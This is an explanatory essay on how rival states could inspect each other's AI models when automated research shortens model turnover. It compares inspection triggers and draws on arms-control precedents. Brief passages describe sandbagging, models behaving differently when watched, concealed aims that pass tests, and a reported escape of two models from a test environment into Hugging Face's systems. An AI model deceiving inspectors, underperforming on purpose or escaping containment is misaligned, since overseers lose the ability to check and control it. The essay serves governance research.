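# Inspecting a rival state's AI when automated research produces new models faster than inspectors can examine them

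## Why rival states would inspect each other's AI models

Inspecting a rival state's AI means examining the advanced models its developers have built to determine whether they keep to an agreement. One government may do this itself, or an international body may do it for several. The idea comes from arms control. Two states may both prefer that neither builds a certain kind of AI system, because it could escape control or give the other side a military advantage, but each will still build it if it suspects the other of doing so. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but don't, because neither can rely on the other. The paper argues that a reliable way of checking compliance can make an agreement workable.

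Inspecting a model takes time, and AI developers replace their models often. They may replace them much faster under automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial share of the research and development. Inspectors could then finish their report on a model after its developer has replaced it.

Something close to this happened on 30 September 2025, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its findings on three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scores. The best of the three DeepSeek models was V3.1, which DeepSeek had already replaced with V3.1-Terminus on 22 September. DeepSeek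 had also released V3.2-Exp on 29 September, one day before the American report.

The damage to the findings was probably small, since DeepSeek (2025) described V3.2-Exp as performing on par with V3.1-Terminus. But Terminus had improved at programming tasks, and software engineering was one of the two fields where CAISI had found DeepSeek furthest behind. Readers of CAISI's report could not tell how much of that gap the upgrade had closed.

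A British case from 2026 is more troubling. In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on simulated cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts but could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower". In May AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in its development. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The model still had the same name, but the April result for Cooling Tower was out of date within weeks.

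DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and AISI had access to Mythos Preview before its release, so neither case was a treaty inspection. Inspectors would get less help from an unwilling rival.

### How a model is made

The models at issue are mostly large language models. Each consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses the weights to turn input text into output. Developers start with random weights and let a training program adjust them, rather than writing them by hand.

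In the first large training run, the program has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

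Developers then post-train the model. They fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. Post-training can change what a model can do and how it behaves, and developers can repeat it without training a new model from scratch. DeepSeek built V3.2-Exp on V3.1-Terminus, which helps explain how the two versions could appear a week apart.

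The developer may then release the model, either by publishing the weights or by selling access to a copy on its own servers. Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and some models are never released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Inspectors who examined only released models would have missed the prototype.

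### What inspectors can examine

An examiner can read the source code of ordinary software and look for harmful instructions. This does not work for an AI model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, acting together, and no single weight specifies a goal. Researchers can trace some of the computations inside a model, but they cannot yet reliably list the goals it will pursue. Inspectors therefore have to rely on tests, the developer's records and conversations with its staff.

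Tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. For example, in AISI's April result on Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial control systems, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. AISI cautioned that this failure did not necessarily show that the model was weak at industrial attacks, and it expected higher scores with a larger computing budget.

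A model's aims are harder to test than its abilities. A model might behave well under examination and differently afterwards, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a Google DeepMind employee: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raised a similar concern about Chinese models, finding that their behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The committee was writing about commercial adoption from an openly adversarial position, but a treaty inspector would face the same problem.

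Records can fill part of the gap. Inspectors can use training logs, data sets and accounts of chip use to reconstruct how a developer made a model, and can compare these records with what researchers say in interviews. All of this depends on the inspected state's cooperation. It also exposes secrets, since an inspector who takes a copy of the weights has the model itself. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that a state must be open to prove its compliance but believes this openness will make it less secure.

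### The parts of an inspection regime

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process that lets member states assess each other's compliance with an agreement. They call the state being examined the Prover and the state examining it the Verifier. In most agreements between rivals, each state would be both. Some verification doesn't need the Prover's permission, such as photographing a data centre and its power lines by satellite. But satellites cannot show what the chips inside are computing, so Harack and colleagues place most of their hope in methods that need the Prover's active help.

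Cooperation normally begins with a declaration, in which a state formally states what it has. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of missiles and the sites that held them, and inspectors visited the sites to check the lists. An AI declaration would list models, chips and training runs.

Inspectors then have to establish that the declaration is correct, meaning that the listed items are as the state described them. In a small civilian analogue, DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 model presented it as competitive with the leading American models on a range of benchmarks. CAISI tested V4 Pro on benchmarks it had committed to beforehand, so that it could not pick them by result, and found worse performance on some reasoning and agent tasks that DeepSeek's report had left out. While a company selling a model has reason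 to overstate its abilities, a state under a treaty limit would have reason to understate them. Understatement is harder to catch, because an inspector must get the model to do more than its owner admits it can.

A declaration can be accurate but incomplete, so inspectors must also check for omissions. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq. During the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991 it discovered a large enrichment programme that Iraq had never declared, and the agency's members later agreed on a protocol with wider rights of access. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek don't check for completeness, because they cover models DeepSeek chose to publish. Undeclared models would also be easier to hide than enrichment plants, since the weights of even a very large model fit on a few storage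 drives, although the chips that train it take up much more room.

Most visits under such a regime are routine inspections at declared sites under agreed rules. A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a place where one state suspects another of cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives every member the right to demand one, but no member did so in its first twenty-five years. Openly accusing another government has political drawbacks for the accuser, and an AI agreement that relied on challenge inspections to find hidden models would have to account for them.

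The outcome that matters for an AI model is clearance, a finding that the model meets the terms of the agreement. Inspection time runs from the inspectors' first access to the model until they reach a finding the inspecting state accepts.

### What an agreement might ask inspectors to confirm

How hard inspection is depends heavily on what the two states have promised. A cap on the FLOP that a developer may spend on training a model is probably the easiest promise to check. Inspectors would compare the declared figure with records from the chips, and would not need to understand the model. But Harack and colleagues assume that better algorithms may rapidly raise the capability available from a given amount of computing, so a cap that seemed safe when the parties signed could later allow dangerous models. They also assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over many data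 centres with little loss, so inspectors could not check only the largest sites.

The parties might instead forbid a capability, such as breaking into defended networks without human help. This ban would be closer to what they fear, but inspectors would have to prove a negative by testing, and Mythos Preview showed that they would have to do so again for each new version.

A third possible purpose is to confirm a model's objectives, for example that it follows its stated instructions and has no hidden loyalty to one government. No existing test can confirm this. CAISI counted how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found four times as many from DeepSeek's models as from the American models it tested. But this test measures what models write when asked, so a model with a concealed aim could pass it.

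States could also restrict research itself, for instance by forbidding AI systems to design their successors without human direction. Inspectors would then have to judge an activity that may leave nothing distinctive to examine. Permitted and forbidden experiments can use the same chips and staff, and look alike from outside the building.

Harack and colleagues judge that rules about data-centre computations cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort, including special hardware in the data centres and a jointly trusted facility for confidential checks. Even then, they expect only limited verifiability for rules on AI-enabled weapons. Their optimism about data centres also applies to size limits, because hardware that proves which computation ran can also prove how large it was. It applies much less to rules about objectives, because an inspector could know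 exactly how a developer trained a model and remain unsure what the model will do.

### No treaty, and a letter asking for tools

No AI inspection treaty exists as of December 2026. Washington and Beijing have discussed AI safety, but even their planned channel for reporting serious incidents was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Governments currently test a rival's published models without its help. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one such test, in which the two allied institutes jointly examined a Chinese model.

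The wider question entered public debate on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by early August, when Willison wrote about it. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A tally that thezvi reproduced put the signers at about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI arm, so the letter's influence comes more from who signed than from how many. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the wording, as reported in Axios' *AI labs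 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signers write that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They say capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask Washington to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning to limit the speed of that research. They want the tools ready if they become necessary, but do not call for a pause or slowdown now.

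They also disagree about what should follow. In comments collected by The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google calls deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but says he signed because a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer that the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic of the text, thinks it understates the danger and doubts that oversight would do much against AI systems that improve themselves.

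The letter's request implies both inspection and the involvement of China, though the letter mentions neither, because a limit on the speed of research that covers rival countries is worth little unless each can check the other. Some signers drew that conclusion. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and his colleague Jason Wolfe called for the capacity to coordinate internationally and verifiably. A third OpenAI signer, Micah Carroll, expected that at the current pace new models would significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment "every couple of weeks". By comparison, AISI's two reports on Mythos Preview came out a month apart.

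## What counts as a new model for inspection

Two states cannot tell whether their inspectors are keeping up with new models until they agree on what a new model is. Developers change their models constantly, and the changes range from months of computing to an extra line in the instructions given to a model before each conversation. Inspectors could not keep up if every change required a fresh inspection. But if inspection were required only when a model got a new name, a developer could avoid it by keeping the old name.

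A model generation here means a model different enough from its predecessor that an agreement would require a new inspection. A developer's turnover interval is the time between one generation and the next. Both depend on the agreement's trigger, which is the event or measurement that makes a model count as new. The same work by the same developer could produce a new generation every month under one trigger and none under another.

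### Training compute

The most common trigger is training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. It is useful partly because developers can estimate it before a run starts.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in November 2025 that bases its rules on the amount of computation used in training. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming much smarter than people. Training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to report the run in advance and give the coalition's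 technical staff access to its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the staff could ask for copies of the model during training. The draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

The draft also bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, a limit meant for models that existed before the agreement. Nobody can recall published weights, but governments could still stop people from modifying them heavily.

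MIRI's authors would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute is an imperfect substitute, and any fixed threshold allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the size of the first large training run only "sometimes" a proxy for risk, and say that later agreements may have to cover post-training or the running of finished models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors could prove that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train without learning whether that limit addresses the original worry.

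A developer could also stay under a compute trigger by splitting training into smaller runs. MIRI's thresholds apply to each training run, so a developer could spread an update of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP over slightly more than 500 runs, each just below 10²² FLOP. The parties could prevent this by adding up the compute from all the runs that contribute to one model.

### Measured capability gain

The parties could instead agree on a set of tests and count a model as new when it beats the last inspected model by a certain margin. This is closer to what they care about. But a model can be scored only after training, so the developer already has it when the parties find out whether it needs inspecting. Running the tests also requires a small inspection.

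Scores are noisy too. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded at the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for an earlier one. If the two had been equally capable, chance alone would still have put the newer one at least that far ahead in about one comparison out of eight. Inspectors could reduce the noise by running many more attempts, but this would take longer.

Tests also miss most changes in a model's aims. A developer could train its model to do badly on the agreed tests, or improve it in steps that are each smaller than the margin. Comparing each model with the last inspected one, instead of its immediate predecessor, would catch improvements made in small steps, but not deliberate underperformance.

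### Elapsed time

The simplest trigger is a regular schedule. California uses one in SB 53, a law on the largest AI models that the state enacted in September 2025. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they specify (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

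Inspections on a fixed schedule miss what happens between them. If OpenAI's Micah Carroll is right that new models could significantly raise the stakes every couple of weeks, about six such models could appear between quarterly inspections. When progress is slow, inspectors would be re-examining a model that hasn't changed.

If inspection dates are fixed, a developer could introduce its largest upgrade just after the inspectors leave and use it for almost the whole interval before the next inspection. Random dates would make this harder to plan, but a developer could still replace a model before anyone had inspected it.

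### Change of use

A model's danger also depends on how its owner uses it. Inspectors who cleared a model for answering customers' questions might reasonably want to examine it again before it starts designing experiments for its successor, even if its weights haven't changed. A model's first use in AI research matters especially because it could speed up the development of every later model.

SB 53 comes fairly close to this trigger. It requires large developers to explain how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but it doesn't define "extensively". The European Union's AI Act is weaker on this point because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A treaty that copied this definition could miss a model like the OpenAI prototype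 involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

Deciding when research use begins is difficult. Staff may first ask a new model to fix a few bugs, then to run small experiments, and later to choose which experiments to run. A developer could describe months of this as testing. The parties would need something they can measure, such as the share of research computing that the model directs without a person approving each experiment. Even with a good measure of use, they would miss a model that becomes much more capable while doing the same job.

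### Tools around an unchanged model

A model's abilities also depend on the software around it. Developers can give a model internet access, a longer memory, a program for running code, or a way to coordinate many copies of itself, all without changing its weights. They can also let it compute for longer.

MIRI's draft excludes methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as prompting, from its list of restricted training methods. This keeps the rule manageable, but a developer could have a model inspected while it has only basic software tools, then give it better ones. Requiring a new inspection whenever the tools change would fail within days because engineers change them all the time.

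A more practical approach would be to inspect each model with the strongest tools its developer has. The agreement could then require a new inspection only for listed changes, such as connecting the model to the internet for the first time or letting it start copies of itself. Inspectors would still miss an invention that wasn't on the list, so the parties would have to update it regularly.

### How existing laws treat modified models

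California and the European Union have both had to decide what happens when someone modifies a model, and their answers differ.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative. A model that starts below the threshold can therefore cross it through later updates.

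A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model above the threshold or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The law mostly lets each large developer decide what "substantially" means and explain how it decides in its own published framework. This may work inside California, where the state can penalise violations. It would be a poor rule between rivals, since each government would have an incentive to call its own updates minor. The requirement also applies only on deployment, which the law defines as making a model available to a third party, so an update that stays inside the company doesn't need a report.

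The European rules treat changes made by a model's original developer differently from changes made by other firms. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its first large training run, and anything the original developer does to it afterwards counts as part of the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that such development is "never a new model". The developer must still keep its documentation current and, for the riskiest class of models, assess the risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions.

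Another firm that modifies the model may become responsible for a new one. Under the Commission's indicative test, this happens if the firm used more than a third of the original model's training compute on the modification. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP for the riskiest class, so the substitute limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the normal limit would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A modification of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore count only if the firm neither knew the original figure nor could estimate it.

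The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the one-third line, and that this lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. It also notes that the guidelines are not legally binding. The one-third rule was a sensible way to decide who should be responsible for a model after a second company changes it. But a treaty would mostly deal with updates by the original developer, which never count as new models under the European guidelines.

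### "New types" of missile

American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem with missiles. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile, so they had to define how far a state could modify an old missile before it became new. They agreed to count a missile as new if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant from existing missiles, or if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight it could carry towards a target) differed by more than 5%.

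The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 as its one new type under SALT II. It then tested the SS-25, which it described as a modernised version of the SS-13, a 1960s missile. The Reagan administration concluded that the two missiles' throw-weights differed by more than 5% and called the SS-25 a prohibited second new type. The Soviet Union rejected this comparison. The two sides could not settle the matter by inspection, because the treaty provided for none and never formally entered into force. In 1986 Reagan cited Soviet violations as a reason for no longer observing the treaty's limits.

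START I, signed in 1991, required larger differences for most measurements. A missile with the same stages and propellant types counted as new if its launch weight or length changed by at least 10%, or the diameter of its first stage by at least 5%. A change in throw-weight counted only if it was at least 21% and the length of the first stage also changed by at least 5%.

Under SALT II, a state wanted its modified missile to count as an existing type, but START I partly reversed that incentive. It didn't allow a state to raise the number of warheads attributed to an existing type, so a state that wanted more warheads on a missile had reason to call it new. When Russia tested the multiple-warhead RS-24 in 2007, some American critics said it was really a Topol-M, which Russia had declared with a single warhead. Russia denied any violation, and the dispute was still unresolved when the treaty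 expired in 2009.

An AI agreement would probably create the same incentive as SALT II to describe a new system as a modification of an old one, because calling an update "new" would bring in the inspectors. It would also lack some of the physical measurements that helped with missiles, since an update can leave the number of weights and the model's design unchanged. The SS-25 dispute suggests that the parties should at least jointly record the original model's training compute and test scores when the agreement begins, so that they don't argue about the baseline years later.

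### One year of updates under different rules

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then updates it every month for a year, using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each time, or 10% of the original training compute. The table shows how many inspections each rule would require after the first inspection of the base model.

| Rule for a new inspection | Inspections in the year | Updates that trigger them |
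|---|---:|---|
| One training run exceeds 10²² FLOP | 12 | All |
| One update exceeds a third of the base model's compute | 0 | None |
| Updates since the last inspection together exceed a third of the base model's compute | 3 | 4th, 8th and 12th |
| Updates since the last inspection together exceed a third of all compute spent on the model up to that inspection | 2 | 4th and 9th |

The first rule uses only MIRI's lower threshold. The full draft would prohibit the base model and all of these updates.

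The per-update rule is clearly too weak. By the end of the year the developer has spent 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on updates, 120% of the compute used for the original training, and inspectors have never returned. A cumulative count solves this. Three updates add up to 30% of the base model's compute, and the fourth brings the total to 40%, which crosses the one-third threshold. The count then resets to zero.

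Small differences in drafting matter. In the last row, the threshold rises as the model accumulates training, so after each inspection the developer can do more training before the next one is due. Negotiators who agreed on "a cumulative third" without specifying a third of what could disagree by the ninth month.

Under SB 53's cumulative count, the model would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations with the tenth update and exceed it with the eleventh. The law would then cover the model, but the developer would still decide which later updates were substantial.

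None of these rules measures how much an update changes the model. A short period of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks may matter more than a much longer one on grammar. Compute triggers catch updates that use a lot of compute, so the other triggers have to catch small updates with large effects.

### Distilled, merged and continuously learning models

Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. By the usual rule of thumb, training a student model with 10 billion weights on 6 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to train the base model in the example. A 10²² FLOP trigger would catch the student, but a one-third rule measured against the parent's compute would not.

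The European Commission does not count the parent's training compute towards the student's total, but it does count the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, including data the developer throws away. The total is a reasonable estimate of the student's own training, but it doesn't show where the student's abilities came from. A treaty could add a rule that a student of an uninspected model always needs its own inspection.

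A developer can also merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computing. MIRI's draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's weights through a search or learning method, so plain averaging arguably isn't a training run. The Commission's guidelines, however, cover merging by counting the compute used to train the original models.

Counting a merged model's training compute needs care when the two models it came from share an ancestor. Suppose a developer makes two separate updates to the example's base model and merges the results. If the parties count the shared base once, the merged model's total is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they count it twice, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and a merge that took a few minutes of arithmetic would appear to have doubled the model's training. Counting shared training once is more sensible, but the merged model could have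 a new combination of abilities that the low total doesn't reflect. The agreement should probably treat any merged model as new unless quick tests show that it performs like the models it came from.

A system that learns continuously has no separate updates to count. If it used the same 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, it would add another 10²² FLOP about every hour and a half. A cumulative one-third rule would require an inspection roughly every 100 days, which is at least possible.

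The model also changes while inspectors examine it. Scher and Thiergart suggest confirming that the weights under evaluation are the same as those in use, but for a system like this the two would soon diverge. The developer would have to save copies at agreed times for inspectors to examine, and limit how far the working version could differ from the last inspected copy. If many copies learned separately from different users, each would gradually become a different model, and the parties would need to decide how many to sample.

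### Which triggers to combine

The best basis for an agreement is probably cumulative compute, counted from the last inspection against a baseline both sides have recorded. This measure still works when a developer splits a training run or when a model learns continuously. It needs the special rules for distilled and merged models, and a time limit so that a developer cannot avoid inspection indefinitely by making small, efficient improvements.

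Time and compute limits work well together because the time limit sets a minimum frequency for inspections and heavier training brings them sooner. If inspections could be at most three months apart, the example developer would face four a year, and the one-third rule would never trigger one. If the developer doubled the size of its monthly updates, every second update would cross the one-third line, and inspectors would come six times a year.

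A model's first substantial use in AI research and the listed changes to its tools should each trigger an inspection, regardless of the other counts. A large jump in capability test scores should bring an inspection forward, but flat scores should never cancel one, because a developer can deliberately keep them flat.

Any such list will go out of date quickly, and rivals may not agree on changes in time. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China accepted it.

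## How fast automated research could replace one model with the next

Inspectors have to cope with both how often a developer produces a new model and how much better each model is than the last. Frequent updates can make a finding out of date before inspectors deliver it, even if each update is small. A large jump in ability can make an inspection fail even when inspectors have plenty of time, because their tests may be too easy for the new model or may not cover what it has learned to do.

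The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the 2026 release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a significant jump in the hacking ability of leading models. By November the gains were smaller and less even. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more software vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1 on one of Anthropic's internal tests. On the company's other hacking evaluations, it was roughly level with Opus 5.5, a model from seven weeks earlier.

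If a developer chooses to finish half as many models while making the same research progress, each model improves on the last by twice as much. An agreement that limited only the number of new models would therefore encourage developers to save up their improvements.

### Release dates in 2026

Anthropic sells its most capable general model as Fable and recommends its Opus line for everyday tasks. Its *Claude Fable* dates the launch of Fable 5 to 9 June, and its *Announcements* dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November.

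| Model | Released in 2026 | Days since the model above | Days since the last listed model of the same line |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | – | – |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 45 | – |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 39 | 84 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 | 60 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 48 | 69 |

Four intervals between models are too few to show a trend, so the average of 38 days is a better guide to the present rate. The intervals seemed to be shrinking fast in September, but the next one was the longest in the series.

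OpenAI released its largest models further apart. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later, on 17 November. The company's cheaper models can follow each other much faster. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, on 29 September.

These dates give an imperfect count of model generations, because what counts as a generation depends on the trigger for inspection that the parties choose. Some releases would give inspectors no extra work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says the two are the same model with different safeguards. Sonnet 5, released on 30 June, performs close to the older Opus 4.8 at a lower price, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). Using Anthropic's own definition of a generation would produce too few inspections, since the company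 says Fable 5 introduced its fifth generation and every model in the table has a version number beginning with 5.

Release dates also miss models that a developer keeps to itself. OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra but held it back in September, so its public releases went from 6.0 to 6.2. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope.

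Developers or governments may keep more of their models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected this. The main reasons interviewees gave were that selling a model that speeds up research would help competitors, and that serving customers takes up chips that the developer could use for its own research. Others pointed out that companies need revenue. The sample was also small and self-selected, since the interviewers had invited 182 people.

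The need for revenue has mattered a good deal so far. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra even though it is the company's first public model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to OpenAI safety documentation cited in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's April 2025 rules defined this threshold as an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

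Inspectors may learn more about coming jumps in capability from the start of a large training run than from a launch date. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has moved pre-training (the first large training run) of its next frontier model from November to January to improve safety and security. If that run takes three months, the new base model cannot be ready before April 2027. Anthropic could still release several updates to its existing models before then.

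### How much of the research AI systems already do

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe "led" work as work that AI completes autonomously with only high-level human supervision. The paper's 22 authors include OpenAI and Anthropic staff.

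The share of work that AI leads has risen steeply, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure. The share also doesn't measure how fast research goes. If Claude did 26% of a project instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the remaining work could increase that speedup, while the time people spend checking its output would reduce it.

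Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, records no sustained twofold speed-up. That is consistent with a modest gain of this kind. A smaller speed-up could still matter to inspectors, since a speed-up of 1.5 times would cut a 38-day interval between models to about 25 days.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention, so "intern" seems a fair description.

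Research also requires taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. IFP finds the evidence here less clear than for programming, though models are improving. In one project on an open safety problem, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days. The problem had a measurable score, which many research decisions lack. METR, a group that tests AI systems, projects in a simple forecast that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested full automation by 2028.

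### The feedback model

Better models can help researchers build their successors, which can then help even more. Whether this accelerates progress depends on whether the research effort grows faster than the problems get harder. Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, which includes algorithms, data and training methods, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the amount of research work. The exponent λ sets how much extra work speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the work doubles the rate of progress, and at lower values the extra researchers achieve less because they duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 0, a research staff of fixed size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. At higher values, this percentage shrinks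 as the software gets better.

After full automation, AI systems do all the research work, so E depends on A. Chan and colleagues assume that E rises in proportion to A. This makes sense if better software lets models run on less compute, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers. The assumption is weaker if better software makes models smarter instead, and Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable in that case.

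Replacing E with a multiple of A gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Researchers usually compare the two exponents using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Progress continues at a constant percentage rate when r equals 1 and slows when r is below 1.

The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that models as good as human experts would cost about as much to run as today's.

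The estimates of r come from 2025 work by Ho and Whitfill, who compared past progress in three subfields of AI research with the number of people publishing in them. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate rises with A^0.39.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of training. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which together take roughly 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

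The effect on inspectors depends on how developers divide up this progress. If an agreement counted each doubling of A as a generation, the time between generations would fall from 4.5 months to about 16 days by the ninth doubling. If Anthropic instead kept releasing a model every 38 days, each model would be nearly seven times better than the last on this measure, compared with about 21% better at the present pace of progress.

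These figures are much less certain than they look. The 90% credible intervals for r in the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which progress would fade. Even within the central range, with β at 1, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 31 months if r is 1.2 and about 9 months if r is 1.9.

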